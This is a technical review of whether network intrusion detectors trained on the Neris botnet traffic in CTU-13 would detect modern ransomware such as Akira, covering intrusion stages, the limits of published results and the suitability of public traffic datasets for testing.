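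The equivalent argument for malware starts from behaviour the malware can't avoid, such as a spam bot contacting many mail servers. If a detector that relies on this behaviour detects Neris, there is good reason to expect it to detect similar spam bots. But the argument covers only malware that needs the same behaviour, and it requires evidence that the detector relies on that behaviour. Researchers can look for this evidence by changing incidental details, such as packet sizes or the bandwidth cap, and checking whether the detector's verdicts stay the same. They also need to measure how often harmless machines on the new network behave the same way, because recording more infections can't show this.

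One scenario can also refute a general claim. If a developer says a detector catches every botnet and it misses Neris, the claim is false. But the test needs correct labels, intact packets and all the features the detector expects. When aRGus's forests missed most of Neris with 12 of their 40 features absent, the result counted against that installation but not necessarily against the trained forests. A claim that a detector catches most botnets is much harder to refute, because a detector that misses only 5% of families still has a 5% chance of failing on one drawn at random.

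Finally, one scenario can show that something is feasible, provided that the test data were separate and the detector didn't succeed through a shortcut. The forests that recognised Neris in a scenario absent from their training data showed that traffic summaries without packet contents can be enough to identify at least one real botnet. Neris alone also works well as a routine software check, because if a detector caught it before an update and misses it afterwards, the developers have probably broken something.

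## How does modern ransomware traffic differ from Neris traffic, and do older detectors catch it?

Neris ran unattended on an infected machine and mostly contacted servers outside the university. In many recent ransomware attacks, attackers log in to the victim's network and work through it by hand for hours or days. They run the program that encrypts files only at the end.

The DFIR Report, a group of analysts who reconstruct real attacks from logs, describes one such intrusion from July 2025 in *From Bing Search to Ransomware*. It ended with Akira ransomware encrypting file servers about 44 hours after the first infection. How much of the intrusion a detector could have recorded depends on where its sensor was. A border sensor records traffic between the organisation and the internet, while an internal sensor records traffic between the organisation's own machines, but only on the links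 it monitors.

### Entry and command and control

In the July 2025 case, a user searched Bing for OpManager, a network monitoring program, and downloaded an installer from a lookalike website. An IT administrator then ran it on a server. It installed the real OpManager together with BumbleBee, a program that downloads more malware. A border sensor would record the installer download as one web connection, probably lasting a few minutes at most. Its packet and byte counts would not distinguish it from any other software download.

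Attackers often enter with a password instead. Cynet's *1H 2026 Examination of Cyber Hostility and Operations* (2026), a security company's report, lists stolen credentials and a login to the victim's VPN, its remote-access service, as the first two steps in all its Akira cases. The DFIR Report's *Cat’s Got Your Files* (2025) describes an attack with another ransomware family, Lynx, that took about 178 hours over nine days. It began with one successful logon to an internet-facing machine over the Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP), which is used to operate Windows computers remotely. In flow records, a login with a valid password looks like an employee's login.

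Password guessing leaves a clearer trace. *Reconstructing an Akira Ransomware Kill Chain from Perimeter and Endpoint Logs* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) describes an attacker who tried passwords on one forgotten VPN account for about six hours from a single address. A border sensor would record a long series of short, similar connections. Santander Pelaez recommends an alert at 50 failed logins an hour from one source, which would have fired within 30 minutes.

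Once BumbleBee was running, it looked up a series of computer-generated domain names, several of which didn't exist, and then connected to two servers on port 443. Repeated failed lookups are a useful sign of infection, but they appear in DNS query logs rather than in flow records, which show only small exchanges with the organisation's own name server.

About five hours later, BumbleBee fetched AdaptixC2, an open-source remote-control tool, and traffic to one of BumbleBee's servers briefly rose. AdaptixC2 then contacted its own control server over HTTP for the rest of the intrusion, except for a break between days three and five. The attacker also installed RustDesk, a legitimate remote-desktop program, on two servers. A sensor at the network border could record all of this.

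This is the stage that most resembles Neris. The 300 HTTP requests that Neris sent to one suspected control server averaged about one a minute. Both infections produced repeated exchanges with the same outside address, so features such as how regular the gaps are could transfer, though the cut-offs might not, because message sizes and intervals differ between tools. Remote-desktop sessions are harder to compare, since they last for hours and their timing depends on when a person uses the mouse and keyboard.

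The Swiss telecommunications company Swisscom investigated a second intrusion from the same campaign, in which the attacker connected through Cloudflare, a service that carries traffic for many ordinary companies. According to The DFIR Report, the attacker probably used generative AI to write the script that set up this connection. The traffic still came from Cloudflare's standard software, so a flow record would look the same whoever wrote the script.

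### Reconnaissance and lateral movement

Soon after AdaptixC2 started, the attacker used it to scan the internal network for machines that offered file sharing, remote desktop or directory services. The attacker scanned again on days three and five. In flow records, a scan appears as a burst of tiny flows from one machine to many others, often without a reply. Only a sensor inside the network would record these flows.

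Neris also contacted thousands of addresses in scenario 1, so a feature that counts destinations on any port could respond to both. But the forest that Ongun and colleagues trained on Neris relied heavily on port 25, which a scan of file-sharing ports doesn't use. Harmless scans also make detection harder, because the installer in this case also installed a genuine network monitor, a kind of program that normally contacts many machines.

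A test on the repaired version of CIC-IDS2017 gives some idea of how well detectors recognise these stages without training on them. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), XGBoost detected 10% of port-scan flows and 4% of password-guessing flows when training had excluded those attacks. Neural networks detected at most 7%. A random forest did best but missed about half. Isolation Forest, an anomaly detector, flagged 61% of the scan flows when its threshold allowed alerts on 1% of benign flows, but it averaged only 10.5% across all the unfamiliar attacks. These were staged attacks from 2017, and training and testing used the same network, so a detector trained on another network may do worse.

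A detector can catch a scan without flagging every flow in it. If a scan produces 1,000 flows and a detector flags 10% of them, an analyst still gets 100 alerts about one machine. A low detection rate per flow can therefore be good enough for this stage, provided false alarms are rare.

After the scan, the attacker moved between machines mainly by RDP and eventually reached nearly every machine that offered it. One of the first was a domain controller, a server that manages a Windows network's accounts and logins. An internal sensor records each session as a connection to port 3389 that lasts for minutes or hours. Administrators make similar connections every day, but the pair of machines involved may be unusual. A detector can flag an unusual pair only if it has a history of which machines normally connect to each other. The descriptions of Neris include nothing like this stage.

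Some steps of an attack, such as creating an administrator account, clearing a log or deleting a server's backup copies, happen on a single computer and leave almost no trace in flows. In the attack that Santander Pelaez reconstructed, the firewall log recorded the password guessing and the successful login, but everything after that was visible only in the Windows logs.

### Copying the data out

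On the third day, the attacker sent about 2.5 GB from a domain controller to an outside server over SSH, an encrypted protocol for remote logins and file transfers. The main theft began roughly 39 hours after the first infection, when the attacker used FileZilla, an ordinary file-transfer program, to send data from a file server to an address in Ukraine.

Zeek logged this theft as two connections on port 22. One carried 39.3 GB in 16,362 seconds and the other 41.2 GB in 16,733 seconds, about 4.6 hours each. Both would have been clearly visible to a border sensor. Each averaged about 2.4 megabytes per second, nearly 1,000 times the limit that the Czech team imposed on Neris in scenario 1.

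That cap could mislead a classifier. In scenario 1, only machines other than the bot could sustain a fast upload, so a forest trained on that scenario may treat fast uploads as a sign of benign traffic. It might then rate the upload of a stolen 40 GB archive as less suspicious than an ordinary web request.

Timing is also a problem, because Zeek normally writes a connection's record when the connection ends. The two source ports had consecutive numbers, which suggests that the transfers started almost together, so both complete records would have appeared only shortly before encryption began at about 44 hours. An exporter that writes a record every 60 seconds would have produced 273 records for the shorter connection, and the first would have appeared before nearly all the data had left the network. But each record would have shown a one-minute transfer of about 144 MB, which stands out less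 than 39 GB.

Volume alone is weak evidence, because a company that backs up its files to an outside provider may send this much every night. Cynet reports that attackers in its Akira cases also sent data to Mega, a public cloud storage service that some employees may use too. A better sign would be a file server sending gigabytes to an address it has never contacted before. Recognising that requires records from before the attack, which a classifier trained on Neris does not have for the new network.

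### Encryption over file shares

The attacker started the encryption on the backup server and then ran the ransomware on the file server. Ransomware can encrypt a computer's own disks without sending the files over the network, so even an internal sensor might record nothing. The attacker then ran the ransomware on the domain controller to encrypt folders that other machines shared over SMB. Two days later, the attacker returned and ran it 39 times on the domain controller of a second, connected Windows domain.

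Encryption over a share does produce traffic, because the ransomware has to read each file from the server and write the encrypted version back. Berrueta, Morato and colleagues (2022), in *Crypto-ransomware detection using machine learning models in file-sharing network scenario*, studied what that traffic looks like when SMB itself is encrypted. A sensor can then read only the size, direction and time of each packet. They inferred three kinds of activity from these:

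- a small request followed by a large response is a read;
- a large request followed by a small response is a write;
- a small request followed by a small response is a short command, such as opening, renaming or deleting a file.

In one recording, ransomware wrote data in about 80% of seconds, compared with less than 1% for an office user. A user who duplicated a whole folder read and wrote even faster than the ransomware, because copying doesn't involve encryption. But the ransomware sent far more short commands than that user, because it has to delete or rename the original files and often leaves payment instructions in each folder.

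Standard flow records lose most of this detail. SMB uses a single connection between a client and a server, and a record of that connection may combine hours of work into one total for each direction. The result is a long flow on port 445 with many bytes both ways, which someone editing video on a shared drive could also produce. Counting short commands requires packets or a specialised exporter. The sensor also has to be close to the file servers, because this traffic never crosses the network border.

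When one machine encrypts the files of many others, the others don't have to run any malware. They only answer what look like normal requests from a trusted machine. A detector that scores each computer separately would have to flag the domain controller, which normally exchanges traffic with most of the network.

There may also be little time to react. Santander Pelaez estimates that encryption took up perhaps 5% of the attacker's time in the network. In Swisscom's case, the attacker began encrypting only nine hours after entry. In the Lynx case, The DFIR Report found that the attacker logged in to several backup and file servers over RDP and deployed the ransomware there, so much of the encryption may have produced no SMB traffic.

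### Extortion without encryption

Some groups skip encryption, steal data and demand money to keep it private. These attacks produce no file-share activity to detect, and the outgoing transfer may be the only large trace. Sometimes the victim's network lacks even that trace. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, describes five such campaigns in *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026). The group CL0P broke into widely used file-transfer or storage products and copied the data of many customers. Often the whole attack took place outside the victims' networks, where their sensors could not have recorded it.

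This kind of extortion can still be very profitable. The average ransom payment in Coveware's figures rose by 176% to $1.88 million in the second quarter of 2026. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to a few very large payments over stolen data, with a campaign against law firms as a major cause. However, Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered an attack, found that encryption was becoming more common. A detector for modern ransomware therefore needs to recognise theft and encryption separately, since either can occur without the other.

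### What could carry over from Neris

The table compares scenario 1 with the July 2025 Akira case. The last column is a judgement based on the behaviour described above, because nobody has measured it.

| Behaviour | Neris | Akira intrusion | Could a learned feature carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated contact with one outside server | HTTP requests to a control server | AdaptixC2 over HTTP for days, with a break | Possibly, if sizes and intervals are similar |
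| Many destinations in a short time | Thousands of addresses, many of them mail servers | Scans of internal machines | Only if the feature ignores the port and the sensor is inside |
| Connections without a reply | Common when sending spam | Likely during scans | Possibly, with the same conditions |
| Outgoing mail on port 25 | Constant | None reported | No |
| Long, fast uploads | Impossible under the bandwidth cap | Two transfers of about 40 GB | No, and the feature may point the wrong way |
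| Remote-desktop sessions between internal machines | None reported | The main way of moving around | No |
| Mass reading and writing on file shares | None reported | From the domain controller | No |

*MalClassifier*, by AlAhmadi and Martinovic, provides some direct evidence for the row on unanswered connections. It lists typical flows for several kinds of malware. One for Neris is a connection attempt on port 25, with two packets sent and no answer. Those for WannaCry, self-spreading ransomware from 2017, include attempts on port 445 with one packet sent and either no answer or a refusal. Apart from the port, the flows are very similar, so a classifier trained on Neris without port numbers might well flag WannaCry's spread. It would have had less of this traffic to detect in the Akira attack, because the attacker moved mostly through successful logins.

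So a classifier is most likely to transfer on the control traffic and the scans. Those stages also come early, which makes them the most useful to catch. But harmless versions of both are common, so the classifier would need to raise very few false alarms on the new network to be useful in practice.

### No direct test, and a misleading 60%

No published study appears to have trained a classifier on Neris and tested it, unchanged, on ransomware that appeared after 2020. Therefore, no measured result supports the comparison in the previous table. The tests in *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* do not fill this gap because they included no recent ransomware.

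*Efficient Detection of Botnet Traffic by features selection and Decision Trees* (Velasco-Mata, González-Castro and colleagues, 2021) attributes a recall of 60% on NotPetya to AlAhmadi and Martinovic. NotPetya was destructive malware from 2017 that displayed a ransom demand. The original study used CTU-13, so the figure can look like evidence that a classifier trained on old botnets caught 60% of a newer attack.

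AlAhmadi and Martinovic trained their classifier on twelve of the thirteen CTU-13 scenarios and on newer captures from the Stratosphere project, which included four NotPetya samples. They used tenfold cross-validation, which rotates the data through training and testing, so the classifier had trained on some NotPetya samples before it was tested on others. The study therefore did not measure whether a detector trained only on older traffic would catch NotPetya.

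Its task was also different, because every flow in the experiment was malicious and the classifier had to name the right family out of eleven. According to the text, it misclassified 42% of NotPetya's flow sequences, which implies a recall of 58% and is probably the origin of the rounded figure. The most common error was to label NotPetya as Miuref, another malware family, which happened for 26% of the sequences. NotPetya's unanswered connections on port 445 resembled Miuref's on port 443. Labelling NotPetya as Miuref would still raise a useful alarm in practice, but the experiment does not show whether the classifier could separate NotPetya from normal traffic, because it had no option to label traffic as benign.

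Velasco-Mata and colleagues reported a much higher recall on NotPetya, about 97%, from a decision tree with five features. They too had NotPetya in the training data, with 111 flows in total, and used tenfold cross-validation. For comparison, they ran a classifier that used only the source address and the protocol, and its recall was 1.00 on both NotPetya and Neris. Neither input describes what the malware was doing, so the classifier had almost certainly learned which computers were infected, a risk the researchers themselves point out.

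### Ransomware detectors on newer ransomware

Training on ransomware instead of botnets has produced better evidence of transfer. Berrueta and colleagues collected 150 recordings of more than 70 ransomware programs from 26 families encrypting a shared folder. They kept the five newest families (BitPaymer, Shade, Sodinokibi, Phobos and Stop), dated between May 2019 and March 2020, out of training. For benign traffic, they recorded 2,527 hours of real users working with files on a campus server.

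For each second, their software counted the short commands, the bytes read and the bytes written. A neural network then classified windows of 10 to 60 seconds, with three numbers for each second, or 90 for a 30-second window. The team included busy users in the training data so that the network would not learn to treat all heavy activity as ransomware.

Every version of the network detected all five unfamiliar families. Most needed only one window, and the slowest took 120 seconds. With three hidden layers and 30-second windows, the network raised 12 false alarms in 2,477 hours of user traffic that it hadn't trained on, or about one per user every 26 eight-hour working days. An office with 100 similar users would get about four false alarms a day. An analyst could handle that many, but automatic blocking would interrupt people's work.

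The test used later malware, and the result has a plausible explanation. Ransomware has to read and write files to encrypt a share, so the detector relied on behaviour that new families were likely to keep. However, the test covered only five families. By the calculation in the previous section, a detector that missed 45% of families would still have about a 5% chance of catching all five. The time gap was also modest, since the whole collection runs from 2015 to 2020.

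The ransomware traffic came from test runs and the benign traffic from a working campus network, so the neural network could also have learned to tell them apart by a shortcut, using differences between the two environments such as the speed of the file server. Hatungimana, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) similarly argue in *A Hybrid Framework For Crypto-Ransomware Detection In Enterprise Shared Storage* that a model trained on one organisation's users may capture that organisation's habits instead of what distinguishes ransomware.

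They also warn that recordings from 2015 to 2020 may not represent newer ransomware. In the Akira case, for example, the operator set the program to encrypt only a percentage of each file, which is faster. The ransomware then reads and writes less per file but must still open and rename just as many files, which changes the ratio of bytes to short commands. A detector trained on older ransomware might still work, since short commands would remain frequent, but this needs to be tested.

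Hatungimana and colleagues built a newer dataset of 22 ransomware families and 15 harmless programs chosen because they behave like ransomware, which makes the comparison stricter than one with ordinary office work. They report a precision of 99.64% and no missed ransomware. However, the traffic came from one virtual client and one server with 200 files, so the results are weak evidence of how well detection would work in a busy company with many servers.

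Most high scores on ransomware do not involve transfer. For example, *Intrusion Detection System for Ransomware in Network Traffic Using Supervised Machine Learning* (Almulla, Alamri and Frikha, 2026) reports 99.4% accuracy for a decision tree on UGRansome, a public dataset. The training and test records both came from that dataset, so the score is in-distribution.

### How quickly detectors age

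Tests on the same network at different dates suggest that a detector's performance can fall within days. *FlowXpert* (2025) presents a detector tested on MAWI, an archive of traffic from a Japanese internet backbone. After training on traffic from 1 March 2021, it recognised 96.2% of benign traffic a week later but only 43.7% of malicious traffic. A version trained on traffic from 3 June 2023 recognised 69.3% of malicious traffic after one week, but only 54% at a later weekly check.

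Malware as a whole doesn't change that much in a week, so the drops more likely occurred because each day's traffic contained a different mix of attacks and one day of training covered too few of them. If so, they are better evidence of the limits of training on a single recording than of the effect of age, and they are relevant to Neris because a classifier built on one Neris capture may have the same limits. The paper describes the results as promising generalisation, but with a recall of 43.7%, the detector missed more than half of the malicious traffic.

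Harmless traffic can change more slowly. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) tested a model that identifies which of ten online services a connection belongs to, using traffic from the Czech academic network's backbone. Trained on one week of January 2022, the model still had an F1 of 75%, averaged over the services, nearly a year later. Over three weeks, it showed no noticeable decline on TLS, the usual encryption for web traffic, but lost 10 percentage points on QUIC, a newer protocol. A malware detector has to cope with this drift as well as with changes in the attacks.

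Chance can produce differences in detection as large as those people attribute to time. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* trained the same type of neural network five times, each time on a different random sample of flows, and tested it on botnet traffic that none of the training sets contained. One version detected 88.2% of the flows and the other four detected none. Anyone who had trained only the successful version might have concluded that the network transferred well.

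Almost 14 years separate the Neris traffic from the July 2025 intrusion, whereas the MAWI tests cover a few weeks, the Czech test one year and the ransomware collection about five. Extending their rates of decline to 14 years would be guesswork, particularly since the attacker's methods also changed.

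## Which traffic captures can support a test on ransomware?

No commonly used public collection contains labelled packets for a whole modern ransomware intrusion, from the first login to encryption. A tester has to combine recordings that each cover one or two stages, and limit each claim to the stages they contain.

### What a usable recording includes

Packets matter most, because a tester can run the original flow exporter on them and compute features exactly as they were in training, which a frozen detector needs. The Stratosphere Laboratory publishes the configuration files for its exporter, Argus, and the command that converts a packet file into flows in the laboratory's format. If a tester has only flow records that someone else produced, a low score may be due only to mismatched features.

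The tester also needs the malware's family and date, to confirm that the family was absent from training. The date of the recording isn't enough, since a capture recorded in 2025 may contain malware from 2017. Curators can also be unsure of the family. Stratosphere Lab's *Stratosphere Datasets Update*, which introduces an index of the group's captures, says the group names each family "to the best of our knowledge" and warns that some infections may have turned into something else. The index also lists each program's hash, a fingerprint of the file, so others can check the name.

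If the curators give the times of the infection and each later step, a tester can exclude harmless traffic from before the infection and measure how long before encryption an alarm came. Labels should distinguish individual behaviours, because CTU-13 showed that marking all traffic from an infected address as malicious is too broad.

Stratosphere Lab's *Malware Capture Facility Project* says that proper verification needs malware, normal and background traffic. Ideally, all of it comes from one network and one sensor. The sensor's position also has to suit the claim being tested. Berrueta and colleagues describe a monitor that is attached to a switch near the file server and receives a copy of the traffic between users and the server. A monitor in that position can detect encryption over file shares but not an upload to the internet.

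Terms of use can rule out a collection. Stratosphere asks only for a citation, but the copy of the Public University of Navarre's ransomware repository on IEEE DataPort requires a subscription. *ABOUT THIS BLOG*, a page on malware-traffic-analysis.net, warns that users bear all the risk and that antivirus software may flag the site's packet files. Unless a tester prepares for this, the software could automatically quarantine part of the test set.

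### Ransomware that runs for a few minutes

CTU-13 is part of Stratosphere's wider collection, the Malware Capture Facility. Stratosphere Lab's *three years of publishing malware traffic datasets* counts 369 captures and reports that the team found it difficult to provide an analysis of each one. fkie-cad, a German research group that catalogues security datasets, notes that the captures outside CTU-13 received no further study.

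Several of the captures contain WannaCry, and they show how much one family's traffic can vary. WannaCry had a kill switch, a web domain that it tried to contact before doing damage. According to Stratosphere Lab's *CTU-Malware-Capture-Botnet-252-1* (2017), it reached the domain on the morning of 14 May 2017 and encrypted nothing, but still tried to infect computers on the internet. Stratosphere Lab switched the machine off four minutes after infecting it. That afternoon, a fault at the DNS provider made the domain unreachable, so the kill switch did not stop the infection, and the lab let it run for ten and a half minutes.

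In July the team blocked the domain on the machine itself. Stratosphere Lab's *CTU-Malware-Capture-Botnet-292-1* (2017) records that WannaCry then encrypted the files and began attacking other computers, all within 3 minutes and 19 seconds. In Stratosphere Lab's *CTU Malware Capture Botnet 285 1*, a computer was infected with WannaCry over the network and started scanning port 445, but its files stayed intact.

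The most useful WannaCry recordings are a pair from 13 July 2017. *CTU Malware Capture Botnet 296 1* (Garcia, 2017) contains 6.8 MB of packets from a Windows 7 machine that infected a second one, and Stratosphere Lab (2017) published the second machine's traffic. A tester can therefore check a detector on both the attacker and the victim in one successful infection.

These captures contain packets from a known ransomware family, and those with a published timeline also include four to eight minutes of traffic from the same machine before infection. This benign sample is small and the computer was probably idle, but the traffic comes from the same network as the ransomware traffic. For a claim about ransomware in general, all the WannaCry recordings together count as one family in one small laboratory.

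Garcia notes that in another July capture, the infected computer shut itself down and then encrypted its files behind a fake recovery screen. This resembles NotPetya, which encrypts part of the disk before Windows starts. A network detector can catch only what such malware does before the computer shuts down.

Researchers often automate such runs in a sandbox, an isolated machine that executes a suspect program and logs the results. ISOT (2023), a public ransomware collection, provides one packet file for each ransomware or harmless program. *Multimodal Multi-Agent Ransomware Analysis Using AutoGen* (2026) describes a newer set built in the same way. A lone sandbox usually has no domain controller or backup server to break into, and nobody operates the malware by hand, so the recording ends before lateral movement can begin. In the Akira intrusion of July 2025, encryption started 44 hours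 after the first infection.

York University's *BCCC-Mal-NetMem-2025* (2025), one of the larger recent releases, has more than 7.7 million labelled records from isolated Windows machines, but only 32 malware samples in 15 categories, one of which is ransomware. That averages about two samples per category, too few to support a claim about ransomware families.

Collections with far more families exist, but they mostly record what a program does on the computer it infects. *MLRan* (2025) presents one such dataset and reviews several others, including MarauderMap and RanSMAP, neither of which can replace network packet captures. MarauderMap covers 7,796 ransomware samples from 95 families but includes no harmless programs. RanSMAP logs storage and memory access during 1,970 executions of only 12 programs, six of them ransomware, including LockBit and Conti.

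*Ransomware and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, reports that researchers depend on synthetic and sandbox data because sharing real malware raises legal and ethical problems and many victims hesitate to report attacks.

### Encryption over file shares

The Navarre repository covers this stage best. Its 150 recordings average about 20 minutes each and total a little over 50 hours. In *Open repository for the evaluation of ransomware detection tools* (2020), the university's researchers say they released the data because earlier studies had each used private samples, which made their results hard to compare.

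The tests a tester can run depend on which release of the data they get. In *Open Repository*, Berrueta, Morató and colleagues list three files for each sample, covering its DNS requests, its TCP connections and its operations on the shared files. The record of file operations is valuable because it shows when the ransomware read, wrote and deleted files, independently of any network detector. But the TCP file summarises connections and does not contain packets, so anyone who needs to run their own flow exporter should first confirm that the full traffic is available.

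*Ransomware and user samples for training and validating ML models* (Berrueta, 2020) presents a separate dataset that contains only precomputed features, three numbers for each second of traffic. It suits detectors that use the same three numbers, but it can't be converted back into the flows that a classifier trained on Neris needs.

A later version of *Ransomware and user samples for training and validating ML models* adds two packet files. Its "zeroDay" folder is meant to hold only samples from families absent from training, but according to the description, it also holds programs from families in the training set. A tester who relied on the folder's name would overstate how well the detector transfers to new families.

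All 26 families in the repository are new to a detector trained only on Neris, whereas Berrueta and colleagues could hold out only five when testing their own detector. If the Neris detector caught all 26, the 95% upper limit on the share of families it misses would be 1 − 0.05^(1/26), or 11%, compared with 45% for a detector that caught all five. The calculation assumes the families are a random sample, which they aren't, and the newest dates from March 2020.

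Hatungimana and colleagues made their newer recordings on a Windows 10 client with a mapped network drive, a remote folder that appears to the user as a local disk. A tester who can obtain the packets should use them alongside the Navarre recordings, after checking for ransomware families that appear in both.

### Loaders labelled as ransomware

The blog malware-traffic-analysis.net has posted packet files since 2013 and is one of the few free sources that are still current. It mostly covers Windows malware, and recent posts contain far more loaders, password stealers and remote-control tools than ransomware. None of its post titles from 2024 names a ransomware family.

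Older posts do include ransomware. *2017-01-31* (2017) documents Cerber, but part of the traffic it lists came from the decryption link in the ransom instructions. A detector that flags this traffic does so after Cerber has encrypted the victim's files.

A loader capture can be good test data if it is labelled accurately. The DFIR Report's *Nitrogen Campaign Drops Sliver and Ends With BlackCat Ransomware* (2024) describes an intrusion that began when a victim downloaded the Nitrogen malware from a fake software site. Nitrogen brought in Sliver and Cobalt Strike, two remote-control frameworks. The attacker then explored the network, stole passwords and moved between machines before deploying BlackCat. A packet file of the first hour would contain Nitrogen and its control traffic. If a curator labelled that file "BlackCat", a detector could be credited with recognising ransomware without processing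 any BlackCat traffic.

Attackers also use the same loaders and frameworks for purposes other than ransomware, and security testers use Cobalt Strike legitimately. A test on a capture of one of these tools therefore supports only the claim that the classifier detects that tool's control traffic.

Two exercises on the blog show what a tester would have to add. *2025-06-13* (2025) provides 39.3 MB of packets from a network with a domain controller and an infected Windows client. It gives the address range but deliberately leaves readers to identify the infected client, so the tester has to label the traffic. *2026-08-09* (2026) provides 12.8 MB and a list of timed alerts for FormBook, a password stealer, not ransomware.

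The FormBook alerts come from signature rules, so if they were the only labels, only traffic that those rules already catch would count as malicious. Any comparison with a signature system such as Suricata would then favour Suricata, and a learned detector that found other traffic from the same infection would be marked as raising false alarms.

### Attack datasets without ransomware

Ransomware operators scan networks, guess passwords and control machines remotely, so a dataset without ransomware can still support a test of those stages. Two datasets from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, CIC-IDS2017 (2.8 million flows) and CIC-IDS2018 (16 million), include such attacks but have no ransomware class.

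The errors in CIC-IDS2017 are unusually well documented. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (Silva, Pinto and colleagues, 2025) summarises several audits. Engelen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found wrong labels, corrupted attack samples, a badly staged Hulk flood, and mistakes in how CICFlowMeter handled TCP. Rosay and colleagues found further errors in the flow files that were not in the packets. Lanvin and colleagues then found mislabelled port scans and duplicated traffic.

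Small mistakes in handling TCP can create many false examples. When a TCP connection closes, each side normally sends a closing packet. An exporter that ends the flow record at the first one records the remaining packets as a new connection that lasts a few milliseconds. If the labelling script then marks that fragment as an attack because of its address, the classifier learns to treat ordinary closing packets as malicious.

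Liu and colleagues rebuilt the flows from the original packets with an improved exporter and corrected the labels. According to Campos, the repaired 2017 version, CNS-IDS2017, has 91 features instead of 78 and about the same number of flows. The repaired 2018 version has about 63 million flows, roughly four times the original number, so class shares for CIC-IDS2018 are hard to interpret unless a paper states the version. On the 2017 data, the repairs greatly raised the scores on held-out campaigns, but a new exporter can't fix attacks that the original team staged incorrectly.

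Another popular revision converts several datasets to one common set of NetFlow features, which makes cross-dataset tests easier. Campos rejected it because it merges all the flows into one file without preserving their boundaries in time, so a tester can't hold out a whole campaign.

Changing the exporter doesn't guarantee clean data either. HIKARI2021, another intrusion dataset, was built with Zeek instead of CICFlowMeter, but Silva and colleagues report that some of its columns seem to act as record identifiers, which a classifier can memorise.

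GeNIS is a newer dataset of traffic from a simulated small or medium-sized organisation. It contains attacks on web servers, file-transfer servers and the Active Directory servers that manage Windows accounts, launched from two machines in different parts of the network. It also includes simulated office and administrator activity, and idle traffic recorded over a weekend. The original packets are available.

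The training portion of GeNIS has 22,186 reconnaissance flows and 14,426 password-guessing flows, both relevant to ransomware. Another 236,512 flows come from denial-of-service attacks, which most ransomware intrusions don't involve. Attacks make up 92.6% of all flows, so a classifier that labelled every flow an attack would have an F1 of 0.96. Testers should therefore compare any F1 score on GeNIS with 0.96, and would do better to report the false positive rate and the recall for each attack type.

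Traffic from Locked Shields, an annual exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, is closer to that of a human operator, because teams defend virtual networks against live attacks. Leoste (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning and Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, trained a random forest and a neural network on data from the 2023 exercise and tested them on more than 16 million flows. Both reached an F1 above 99% but did notably worse on data from the 2024 exercise. The two exercises therefore offer a rare chance to test a detector on data from a different year while the organiser and type of event stay the same. However, the attacks and networks also change each year, so the drop can't be attributed to time alone, and success would not show that a detector recognises any ransomware family.

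*CTU-SME-11* (Bendl, Valeros and Garcia, 2023) comes closest to meeting the requirements for benign traffic. It contains traffic from 11 devices in Prague, recorded over seven days in February 2023. People who had given their consent used the devices normally. The team infected some devices or exposed them to attacks from the internet, then reset them to restore harmless behaviour. *A Network Dataset of Normal, Malware, Attack, and Background Traffic*, the thesis behind the dataset, reports about 160 GB of packets and 99 million labelled flows, including attacks inside the network and data theft.

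That is about 1.3 million flows per device per day, far more than office work would normally produce, so scans or other automated traffic probably account for most of them. For estimating false alarms, the number of devices, 11, matters more than the number of flows. Participants also could not use personal accounts, which protected their privacy but removed some behaviour found in a real office.

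*CESNET-CC25* (2025) provides 32 recordings of current control traffic from six botnet families, including Mirai and Gafgyt, along with benign flows from the Czech academic network. These families mainly infect routers, cameras and similar devices. The recordings can show whether a detector trained on Neris recognises newer botnets, but they less closely resemble the traffic of an attacker controlling a Windows server.

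### Records that no sensor could produce

UGRansome is probably the least suitable candidate, despite its name. Its original paper, *UGRansome1819*, calls the method used to produce the dataset "fuzzy merging". *Assessing Cyclostationary Malware Detection via Feature Selection and Classification* (Nkongolo, 2023) says that UGRansome combines ransomware data with UGR'16, a dataset of traffic from a Spanish internet provider. The result has 207,534 rows, 14 columns and 16 supposed ransomware families, one of which is "advanced persistent threats", a general term for skilled, long-term attackers. *Ransomware Detection and Classification Using Random Forest* (2024) uses a version with 149,043 rows.

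The dataset's columns rule out a realistic test. *Ransomware detection using stacked autoencoder for feature selection* (2024) lists among them Bitcoin payments, financial damage in dollars and links to ransom addresses. A sensor can't determine the eventual damage from a packet. The three classes to predict are "signature", "synthetic signature" and "anomaly", which don't correspond to malicious and benign. Without the packets behind the rows, a tester can't compute any other features.

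UGRansome also includes Neris. The UGR'16 recording contains inserted Neris traffic, and Nkongolo lists Neris among the threats in the merged data. A classifier trained on Neris could therefore score well on part of this ransomware dataset just by recognising Neris. Nkongolo's random forest reached 99% accuracy on UGRansome, but it was trained on the same dataset, so this is an in-distribution score.

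### The candidates compared

| Collection | Recorded or released | Families and size | Benign traffic | Stage covered | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratosphere's WannaCry captures | 2017 | One family, several short runs, packets | Minutes from the same machine before infection | Spread to other machines, sometimes encryption | Detects one self-spreading family |
| Navarre repository | 2015–2020 | 26 families, 150 runs, over 50 hours | 2,527 hours, recorded separately on a campus | Encryption over file shares | Detects share encryption by unfamiliar families |
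| Hatungimana and colleagues' recordings | 2026 | 22 families | 15 harmless programs | Encryption over file shares | The same, for newer ransomware |
| malware-traffic-analysis.net | 2013–2026 | Many loaders and stealers, a few ransomware families, packets | Little | Entry and C2 | Detects the control traffic of a named loader |
| BCCC-Mal-NetMem-2025 | 2025 | 32 samples in 15 categories, 7.7 million records | None described | First minutes on an isolated machine | Detects these particular samples |
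| UGRansome | 2021 | 16 listed families, 207,534 rows | Merged from UGR'16 | None that can be identified | None about transfer |
| CIC-IDS2017 and 2018, repaired | 2017–2018 | No ransomware, 2.8 million and 63 million flows | Yes, staged | Scanning, password guessing, botnet control | Transfers to staged attacks on another network |
| Locked Shields | 2023 | No family labels, over 16 million flows | Yes, from the exercise | Live attacks by people | Transfers from one exercise to the next |
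| GeNIS | 2025 | No ransomware, about 295,000 training flows, packets | Yes, mostly simulated | Scanning and password guessing | Detects early stages in a small organisation |
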